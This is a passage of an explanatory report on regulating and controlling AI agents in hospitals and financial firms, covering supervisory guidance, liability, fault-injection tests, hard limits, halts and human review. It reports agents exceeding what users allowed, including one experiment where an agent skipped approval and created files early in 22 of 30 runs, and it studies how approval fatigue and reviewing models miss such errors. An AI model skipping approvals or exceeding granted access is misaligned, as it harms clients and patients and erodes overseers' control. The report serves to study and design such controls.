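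A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. Some of the guidance's advice would still suit agents well. For example, comparing the holdings an agent reports with those in the client's accounts would expose the error in the XYZ case.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models breaks a law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice. In August, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, announced a joint final rule on such practices and said it wanted supervisors to concentrate on the most significant risks. Supervisors probably wouldn't act over one unwanted £50,000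 purchase, though they might over thousands of similar ones.

In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, mainly generative and agentic systems. It advises examiners to consider what would happen if a system failed rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

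According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers:

- what an agent may do and which data it may use;
- when a person must review its work or suspend it;
- how the bank monitors rare errors that could cause serious harm;
- how it contains and corrects a failure, including one that involves an outside agent using the bank's services.

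An examiner could use these points to ask whether the bank would have noticed the wrong account. But the framework creates no requirements, so a bank that never tested its agent on empty results would not break a rule simply by failing to follow the framework.

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The federal agencies may go further. In April they planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, though such a request does not itself impose rules (The Daily Record, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said that banking regulators were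 increasing their efforts to contain AI risks.

### Resilience rules and warnings about agents

Operational resilience rules cover failures of a firm's technology. American banks must tell regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to test their systems, oversee technology suppliers and report major incidents. British firms must set limits on how much disruption their important services can tolerate.

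None of these rules would normally require a firm to report the XYZ error, because the broker's systems were working, no data leaked and the service was not interrupted. The rules would be more relevant if an agent made the same mistake in thousands of accounts, but someone would first have to recognize that the mistakes were related.

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, also warned about agents in its 2026 oversight report. It said they might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and take so many steps that firms struggle to reconstruct what happened. The report did not create new duties, but FINRA says its existing rules, including the duty to supervise, apply whatever technology a firm uses.

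Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has taken a similar position. It said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the Consumer Duty and the personal accountability of senior managers. The Bank of England has been more concerned with what many agents could do together. Wang and Saxena cite its mid-2026 warning that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. They also report that in June 2026 Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and correlated trades by agents at brokers.

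### Who is responsible for the empty search

The table shows how each set of rules applies to the two cases, assuming that a company supplied the agent for this purpose and that the hospital or financial firm approved it.

| Rules | Who is responsible | Duty that applies | What is left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, agent exempt from device rules | Doctor and hospital | Ordinary professional care | No device rule requires tests with empty results |
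| US, agent is a device | Maker, with some reporting by the hospital | Control risks and report serious injuries | Injuries nobody links to the agent |
| EU device rules | Maker | Control risks and obtain independent approval | The AI Act's logging and oversight duties, until 2028 |
| NHS standards in England | Maker and hospital | Keep a hazard log and write a safety case | Hazards nobody thought of |
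| Controls on trades | Broker or trading firm | Block orders outside set limits | A normal-looking order that the client did not need |
| Duties on advice | Firm that advises or manages the account | Make decisions that suit the client | Errors that neither client nor firm notices |
| US bank guidance | Bank | No binding duty specific to agents | Any test the bank chooses not to do |
| Resilience rules | Financial firm | Report and recover from serious incidents | Small errors in systems that are working |

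A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by a defective agent could claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive covers injury and damage to property but not purely financial losses, so the client with too many XYZ shares could not claim under it.

### What bankers said about kill switches

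Written rules do not show how well firms could stop a faulty agent or report its errors. The 72% figure that Wang and Saxena cite does not show this either, because the survey it comes from did not find that 72% of banks lack kill switches or reporting procedures.

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) reports a survey of 230 people who work in American banking. When asked in which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared, 37.83% chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols. The rest chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks.

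Every banker surveyed had to name a weakest area, so the true share of banks without these measures could be higher or lower than 72%. A banker whose bank had a good kill switch would still count towards the 72% if its other arrangements were even better, while one whose bank had no kill switch would not count if she thought it was even worse prepared for attacks. Still, these two options would have received half of the answers if people had chosen at random, so the survey does suggest that bankers consider them weak points.

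The claim became stronger as others repeated it. The company's press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026), said that the 34.35% of respondents had reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, then applied the whole 72% to banks, although the article reports the question correctly.

Other answers bear more directly on silent failures. About 37% of respondents said external data was the dependency that created the most systemic risk for their AI, more than chose reliance on similar models or cloud providers. About 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk, more than any other option. These figures reflect respondents' opinions and don't measure the risks themselves. Only about 13% said they had not deployed any agents, and Wolters Kluwer infers from this that most banks are already using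 or planning to use agents in important work with customers. However, the question asked where agents posed the greatest risk, which respondents could answer even if their bank had no agents.

### Agents that people connect themselves

The rules leave the largest gap when a clinician or investor connects a general-purpose agent without involving the hospital or broker. Suppose a doctor gives such an agent access to the patient's record, and the agent makes the same allergy error. If its maker never marketed it for medical use, the agent is probably not a medical device in the United States, the EU or Britain. The NHS standards depend on the hospital knowing about the software, which it doesn't in this case, so nobody will have written a hazard log for the agent.

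A doctor who uses an agent remains responsible for what she prescribes. Privacy law may forbid her from sending a patient's record to the agent's maker, but this protects confidentiality and doesn't ensure that the agent searches the record accurately. The hospital may also be liable for what its staff do, even if it never approved the tool. The rules therefore assign most of the blame to doctors and hospitals, who have little ability to test the agent.

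An investor's own agent is subject to more safeguards, because the broker must still check its orders before they reach the market. But no firm has to check whether a trade suits the investor. The agent's developer might count as an investment adviser if it were paid to give personal advice about shares, but a company that sells a general assistant could argue that it doesn't do this.

Banks have started to restrict this kind of access. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it would not allow just any outside agent into customers' accounts. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an Axios report that some agents had reached accounts and appeared to exceed their customers' instructions.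 Reuters could not immediately verify that report, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

Responsibility for a mistaken payment may depend on how the agent got access to the account. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, argues that sharing a password with an agent can move the loss from the bank to the customer under Regulation E, the American rule on electronic payments. The rule normally makes the bank bear most of the loss from an unauthorised transfer that the customer reports promptly. But if she gives someone access to her account and that person exceeds her instructions, she is liable until she tells the bank to stop the access.

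The rule was designed for cases such as a relative who borrows a bank card. It is unclear whether it applies in the same way to an agent or the company that runs it. An agent that misread a balance and paid a bill twice would probably be acting within the access its user gave it, so the user could have trouble recovering the money from her bank. Regulation E also excludes most purchases of shares, so it would not settle the XYZ case.

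### Are new rules needed?

Patrick Harker, who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that supervisors can use existing tools to make sure that banks' AI operates safely. There is a good case for this view, because brokers must control the orders they send, advisers must know their clients and device makers must manage risks, whether a person or an agent makes the mistake. Under the OCC's framework, AI likewise does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations.

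Detailed rules can also become outdated or be too difficult to apply on time. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, then postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months just before they were due to start. A rule written around today's agents could easily be postponed too.

The opposing argument is that general duties give firms too little direction. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the April guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about agents on their own. It cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The growth figure is weak evidence about agents' errors, because there were few such lawsuits in 2021 and they can concern other matters, such as copyright or defamation. The insurance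 gaps matter more, because there may be nobody able to compensate an injured patient or client.

Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agents from their guidance. In Britain, a parliamentary committee criticised regulators in January 2026 for waiting to see what happened. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must know about the systems they are responsible for.

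The two empty searches support part of each argument. When a firm supplies or approves the agent, existing law usually identifies who is responsible, and another general duty of care would add little. Existing rules do much less to make anyone look for silent errors before they cause harm, and they offer little protection when people connect their own agents.

A duty to report errors would not solve the first problem by itself, because a hospital or broker can only report the errors it has found. The hospital or broker would also have to check a sample of apparently successful tasks against the original records. These checks would require money and staff time, a burden especially for small clinics and brokers. A regulator would have to decide how much checking is enough.

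## What tests and controls would have to cover

A control that stops one kind of error can miss another. For example, checking that a patient number exists does not detect that a potassium result is a week old. The table therefore gives a test, a control and a form of monitoring for each of the six classes of error.

| Error | Test that would reveal it | Control that would contain it | Monitoring that would catch it later |
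|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | Ask questions that only one of two similar functions can answer, such as drugs ordered and drugs given | Offer the agent only the functions its task needs | An expert reviews the calls in a sample of finished tasks |
| Wrong argument | Include patients with the same name, local codes and companies with similar symbols | Typed arguments, and code that compares each identifier with the name the user gave | Track the share of empty results for each type of search |
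| Failed or incomplete response | Return a timeout, an empty list or one page of three | Code that fetches every page and separates "none found" from "query invalid" | Repeat a sample of searches by another route |
| Stale data | Return an old value with its true date, then without a date | Code that rejects values too old for the purpose | Log the age of each value when the agent uses it |
| Misread result | Change the unit, the status or the order of the rows | A unit, time, status and source on every value, with conversions done in code | Recalculate a sample of answers from the original records |
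| Wrong or missing write action | Make a write time out, both before and after it takes effect | Read-only access by default, hard limits, read-back and a halt | Compare the agent's notes with actual orders and trades every day |

### Calls and responses that code can check

A typed argument has a declared form, such as a date, a number within a range or an item from a fixed list. Code can reject a call that breaks the declaration and tell the model what to fix. Bandlamudi and colleagues generated these declarations automatically from each API's published specification, so this control need not take much work. It would reject "last Tuesday" as a date but accept a correctly formatted date in the wrong year.

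To catch errors like that, a validator has to compare the argument with other information. If the doctor names the patient, the validator can compare that name with the one on the record. Having the agent look up clinical codes nearly eliminates invented ones, and the validator can also check that each code is active and that the hospital uses it.

When a search returns nothing, the code around the API can report why. For patient 4471, an informative empty result might look like this:

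```
outcome:          none found
patient 4471:     exists, name and birth date match the request
code 2823-3:      in use at this hospital
access:           all laboratory results
filters applied:  patient, code
pages read:       1 of 1
data held from:   March 2019
```

These lines rule out most other explanations for an empty list, such as a wrong patient number or a missing permission, although the hospital might still file some potassium tests under a second code. For a search with a misspelled date filter, the outcome should be "query invalid", with the name of the filter. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a missing record, a missing or contradictory value, and records that don't meet the question's conditions. An agent that can't answer has to give evidence of which requirement failed.

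Labels on each value let code check whether the agent may use it for a given purpose. A week-old potassium result belongs in a summary of the patient's history but should not determine today's dose. Code can block the second use if each write function specifies a maximum age for its inputs.

### Limits, halts and read-back

An agent needs only read access for much of its work, so its operator can start with that and grant write actions one at a time. An agent permitted only to book blood tests can't prescribe drugs, whatever the model outputs. Hard limits restrict the actions the operator does grant, and in Wang and Saxena's simulated market they worked best when combined with an automatic halt. A limit has to count every account and every pending order. Otherwise an agent could send five orders of £20,000, each within a £50,000 limit, before the first one appears in the client's holdings.

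A halt should cut off the agent's access to the API instead of asking the model to stop. The halt also needs its own request quota. In Barton and colleagues' trading fleet, the protective exits failed because the requests to set them exceeded a quota.

After a write action, code can read the record back to confirm that the order exists. This matters most after a timeout. Suppose an agent orders a repeat potassium test for patient 4471 and the connection drops before the server replies. If the agent sends the order again, nurses may take her blood twice. If it doesn't, nobody may take it at all. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested code that works like this:

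1. Before the write, the code looks for equivalent orders in the patient's record.
2. If the write times out, the code looks again and compares the two lists.
3. If there is exactly one new order, it treats the write as successful.
4. If there is none, it sends the order once more.
5. If there are several, or the search fails, it leaves the outcome open.

In 60 tests, the order had already taken effect when the timeout occurred. With one model, a simple automatic retry created 51 duplicate orders, compared with five when the model handled the timeout itself and none with the read-back code.

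The method assumes that new orders are visible at once and that nobody else is writing to the record. When the server briefly hid new orders, all four models tested with the code failed in all 60 cases. Putting a unique number on each order is more reliable, since the server can then discard repeats, but the server has to support it. Neither method checks whether the dose is right.

### Returning bad data on purpose

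Fault injection means deliberately giving an agent bad data during a test. Software between the agent and the API passes most responses through but alters some. It might empty a list, delay a price, cut off a page or change milligrams to grams. Testers know what they altered, so they can count silent failures.

Zhan and colleagues injected faults into 255 tasks from MedAgentBench. The faults included timeouts, old results, another patient's results and preliminary values that conflicted with final ones. A run succeeded only if the answer was right and the record contained the required changes and no forbidden ones. They also tested protective code that fetches suspect results again, follows page links, checks the patient and status, and reads back what was written.

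| Success rate | No faults | Faults | Faults, with protective code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 88% | 45% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73% | 51% | 76% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 70% | 48% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40% | 25% | 33% |

The columns are not exactly comparable, because some tasks appear more often in the runs with faults. Even on tasks that a model had solved without faults, it failed in 32% to 68% of the runs with faults, depending on the model. All of these models are small, so the rates do not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

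Instructions helped much less than code. In a follow-up, some agents received a checklist that told them to verify the patient, the evidence and the outcome of each write. Qwen3.5's success rate with faults was 54% without the checklist, 51% with it and 72% with the protective code. The corresponding rates were 49%, 60% and 79% for Ministral, and 70%, 69% and 92% for GPT-OSS 20B. For a fourth, much weaker model, the code had no clear advantage over the checklist.

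The protective code sometimes did harm. In one set of tasks, it replaced the server's detailed error messages with a generic one. Judging from the logs, Qwen3.5 then repeated invalid requests because the generic message didn't identify the problem. Its successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. Forbidden changes to the record fell from 12 to none, so a hospital that tracked only forbidden changes would have seen an improvement.

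Agents generally cope better with broken tools than with bad data. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five combinations of model and software passed 92% of tests involving faults in a tool's execution but only 48% of those involving faults in data quality.

Completion rates can hide how badly faults affect an agent's work. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected fault reports from 1,774 open-source projects that connect agents to tools, then injected faults in proportions similar to those in the reports. Every combination of model and software still completed at least 88% of its runs, but the average score for fulfilling the task fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. About 71% of the injected faults were explicit errors, but silent faults may be more common in practice than in reports.

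The result of such a test depends on where the fault occurs. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, a temporary error could hit the protective code's check and never reach the agent's request. When they aimed the error at the request itself, GPT-OSS did slightly worse with the code than without it. *SSCBench* (2026) adds that two runs with the same fault and the same outcome can mean different things, because the agent may have later seen data that contradicted the error in only one of them.

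Tests also have to account for the number of faults in a task. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets the fault rate per step, so longer tasks tend to have more faults. At a rate of 10%, about 94% of tasks with 27 calls would contain at least one fault.

Testers should store each test with the versions of the model, instructions, function descriptions, API and terminology, and repeat it whenever one of these changes. One run before an update and one after are not enough, because in Kraishan's experiment two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. Ruling out rare failures takes far more runs, since n runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

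Monitoring has to continue after release, and error logs are a poor basis for it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a failed tool leaves an error status in the log, but a corrupted result shows up only when the run is compared with a clean one. Live systems have no clean run, so the operator has to create one by repeating a sample of searches.

### QuantHarness: controlling the whole process

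Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, built QuantHarness, which controls an agent while it turns a written request into a tested trading strategy. The work goes through five stages:

1. The agent writes down how it understands the request, including its assumptions, and turns this into exact trading rules.
2. It matches each rule to data that actually exist.
3. It plans and writes the program.
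4. Code validates the program and runs a backtest.
5. A reviewing component recommends accepting the strategy, returning to an earlier stage or giving up.

Code outside the model enforces three boundaries. The information boundary gives each stage only the decisions that still apply, the action boundary offers only the functions that stage needs, and the commitment boundary blocks a result unless the required evidence exists.

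Mao and colleagues compared QuantHarness with four general coding agents on 97 tasks involving Chinese shares. All five systems used GPT-5.5. QuantHarness completed 88 tasks (90.7%), and the others between 72 and 82. Its six-task lead over the best of them could be due to chance. Success also required saved evidence that the program behaved as requested, and Mao and colleagues designed QuantHarness to keep such evidence.

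They then created opportunities for specific failures and removed one boundary at a time.

| Boundary | Failure | With the boundary | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The agent uses a decision that no longer applies | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Action | The agent creates a file before approval | 0 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Commitment | The system accepts a program that changed after review | 0 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

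The zeros for the action and commitment boundaries mainly confirm that the code works. The 22 early files are more informative because they show how often the agent skipped approval when doing so avoided a delay. The action boundary also helped in normal runs, where the agent finished all 30 tasks correctly with it and 23 without it.

QuantHarness saves the inputs, outputs and decisions of every stage. From these records, an auditing model found all the required evidence, and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions they examined. When the same files were in no particular order, the auditor found 43% of the evidence and the researchers could not replay any of the decisions. A record like this might have settled the dispute over Lobstar Wilde's transfer.

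The test covered one model, one market and requests with explicit rules, whereas real investors are often as vague as the simulated one in *FINCosmos*. QuantHarness records its assumptions, but the test didn't check whether an investor would notice a wrong one.

### What human reviewers catch

Human review catches many errors that are visible on the page. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a case in which the share of notes with significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked them. It also warns that omissions are harder to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

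Reviewers do worse when a wrong answer looks plausible. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, diagnosed six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, and the others scored 85%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

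Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. It also reports that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice.

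Frequent requests for approval also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but Hyrax reports that people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) in a test by Anthropic. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval, so independent replication would be valuable.

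Letting users write their own permission rules may not stop agents from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents with user-written rules took 148 actions that went too far, and users had approved 133 of them when prompted. Only 26 of the 140 rules settled a decision in advance, while the rest required the agent to ask. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that these prompts often show a command but not its effect on the user's files.

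An order for amoxicillin looks the same whether or not the patient is allergic to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. To measure how much this matters, Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, put one error into each of 416 copies of correct MedAgentBench runs and compared how often six language models, acting as reviewers, flagged the faulty and the correct versions.

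With only the final answer, the models could not tell the versions apart, and in one set-up they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Seeing the agent's calls helped considerably, and also seeing the record's actual responses helped about as much again, especially with misreported values. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall and made misreported values harder to catch. A human reviewer may respond differently, but still cannot detect a difference that is not on the screen. To review the amoxicillin order, a person would need to see the allergy search, the filters the server applied and the empty result next to the order.

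Ghafouri also compared the reviewing models with a checker that applies fixed rules.

| Share of errors detected | Rule-based checker | Majority of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong clinical code | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types | 71% | 87% |

Together they caught 97%, because each found errors that the other missed. MedAgentBench's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. False alarms remain a problem when errors are rare. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best model's warnings would be genuine.

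### Hazard entry: a missed allergy

The agent ordered penicillin for an allergic patient because a local code hid the allergy from its search. In the earlier hazard analysis's invented figures, 20 penicillin orders a year for allergic patients reach pharmacists and nurses, who stop 15.

Testers can reproduce the error by storing allergies under local codes, as drug classes and in free text. The agent passes if it finds the allergy or places no order.

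The best control removes the cause by having the allergy function fetch every allergy entry for the patient, whatever its code, and refer any it can't interpret to a pharmacist. Suppose this finds nine in ten of the allergies the agent used to miss. The second control holds antibiotic orders for patients with no allergy information. It would stop 95% of the remaining dangerous orders if doctors always checked.

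Doctors would see many such holds. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* cites an American study in which 35.5% of patients had a recorded drug allergy. If one in ten of the other patients lacked a "no known allergy" entry, code would hold about 6,500 of 100,000 orders a year, of which at most about 20 would be dangerous. According to *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, doctors in studies of hospital prescribing override more than 90% of drug allergy alerts and judge most of those overrides appropriate. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit that makes doctors miss genuine alerts.

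| Controls | Dangerous orders that reach pharmacists each year | Patients who receive the drug | One severe reaction about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 | 4 years |
| Hold only, with 90% overridden | 18 | 4.5 | 4 years |
| Full search only | 2 | 0.5 | 40 years |
| Full search and hold, with 10% overridden | 0.3 | 0.07 | 280 years |

A hold that doctors routinely override achieves almost nothing. The remaining risk could also be higher than the table's estimate, because the allergies still missed are the hardest to find. If pharmacists and nurses missed them too, the full search alone would leave one severe reaction every ten years. The hospital can check this by asking a sample of patients about their allergies each month and comparing their answers with what the agent found.

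### Hazard entry: an unadjusted share price

A wrong data setting can make an agent sell a stock for every client at once. Suppose XYZ splits its shares 10-for-1 and the agent requests prices that aren't adjusted for splits. The price appears to fall from $400 on Friday to $40 on Monday, which triggers a rule to sell after a 20% fall. If the agent manages 2,000 accounts with $40,000 of XYZ in each, and selling and buying back costs 2%, the mistake costs $800 per client, or $1.6 million in total.

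A test would replay past stock splits, including small ones, along with real crashes. The agent should hold its shares through the splits and still apply the rule in the crashes.

Three controls act in turn. First, the price function requires the agent to state its purpose, and returns adjusted prices for calculating gains and losses. Second, before any sale triggered by a price fall, code looks for a recent split and compares the value of the whole holding with Friday's. Third, once the agent has sold XYZ in 20 accounts, a hard limit stops it until a person confirms the reason. That person needs to see the split record as well as the price chart.

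If one such split a year would otherwise cause the mistake, and the first two controls stop nine in ten, one mistake gets through every ten years on average and affects at most 20 accounts. This reduces the expected loss from $1.6 million a year to about $1,600.

The first two controls can fail together. If the data vendor records the split late and the broker has not yet credited the new shares, the account shows 100 shares at $40, which looks the same as a crash. A check that reacts only to very large falls would also miss a 5-for-4 split, which lowers the price by 20%. In a real crash, the hard limit would make 1,980 clients wait for someone to confirm their sales. The firm can monitor the controls by comparing every sale near a split with a second data source at the end of the day.

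### Will better models make the controls unnecessary?

Better models will make some checks less important. A type check adds little when an agent always supplies valid arguments, and the newest models already supply invalid ones less often than 2024 models did.

Even a model that reasons perfectly can't infer what a response leaves out. After a timeout, for example, the error message is the same whether or not the order took effect, so the model has to check the record. Better models are more likely to do this, but code can do it every time.

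The evidence is mixed on whether better models handle faults better. Iannillo and colleagues tested two sizes of the same model, and the larger one did not keep a larger share of its original score when faults occurred. In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning models treated bad results as a problem 9 percentage points less often than similar models without reasoning. The reasoning models changed their next action more often but did not recover more often. None of the models tested was a leading model of late 2026, so these results do not rule out that leading models handle faults better.

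Hard limits are also easier to check than the model's behavior, however good the model is. Each new version of a model needs new tests to show that it rarely exceeds a position limit, while the code that enforces the limit is a few lines that a programmer can inspect, and it stays the same when the model changes.

### Do the controls cancel the benefit?

Checking can use up the time an agent saves. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers in New York used only 19.4% of the replies that software drafted for them. They also had more to read because the software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) quotes a researcher's warning that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor", though adapting the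 drafts to each doctor's style cut editing by 26%.

Poorly chosen alerts also burden staff. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them insignificant. A more selective design cut alerts by three quarters, and staff accepted it more readily.

Automatic checks can add little processing or even reduce it. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, the protective code raised Qwen3.5's average number of API calls from 2.7 to 3.3 but nearly halved the amount of text the model processed. On a separate set of read-only questions, it increased the amount of text by 8%.

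Whether an agent still saves time depends on how much of the checking people have to do. Suppose the antibiotic agent saves a doctor five minutes per order, or about 8,300 hours over 100,000 orders. If each of the 6,500 holds takes ten minutes, they use about 1,100 of those hours. But if a doctor had to spend five minutes rereading the record before approving every order, the agent would save no time. For a task like that, the objection is right, and the hospital would do better without the agent until it has a faster way to check the work.
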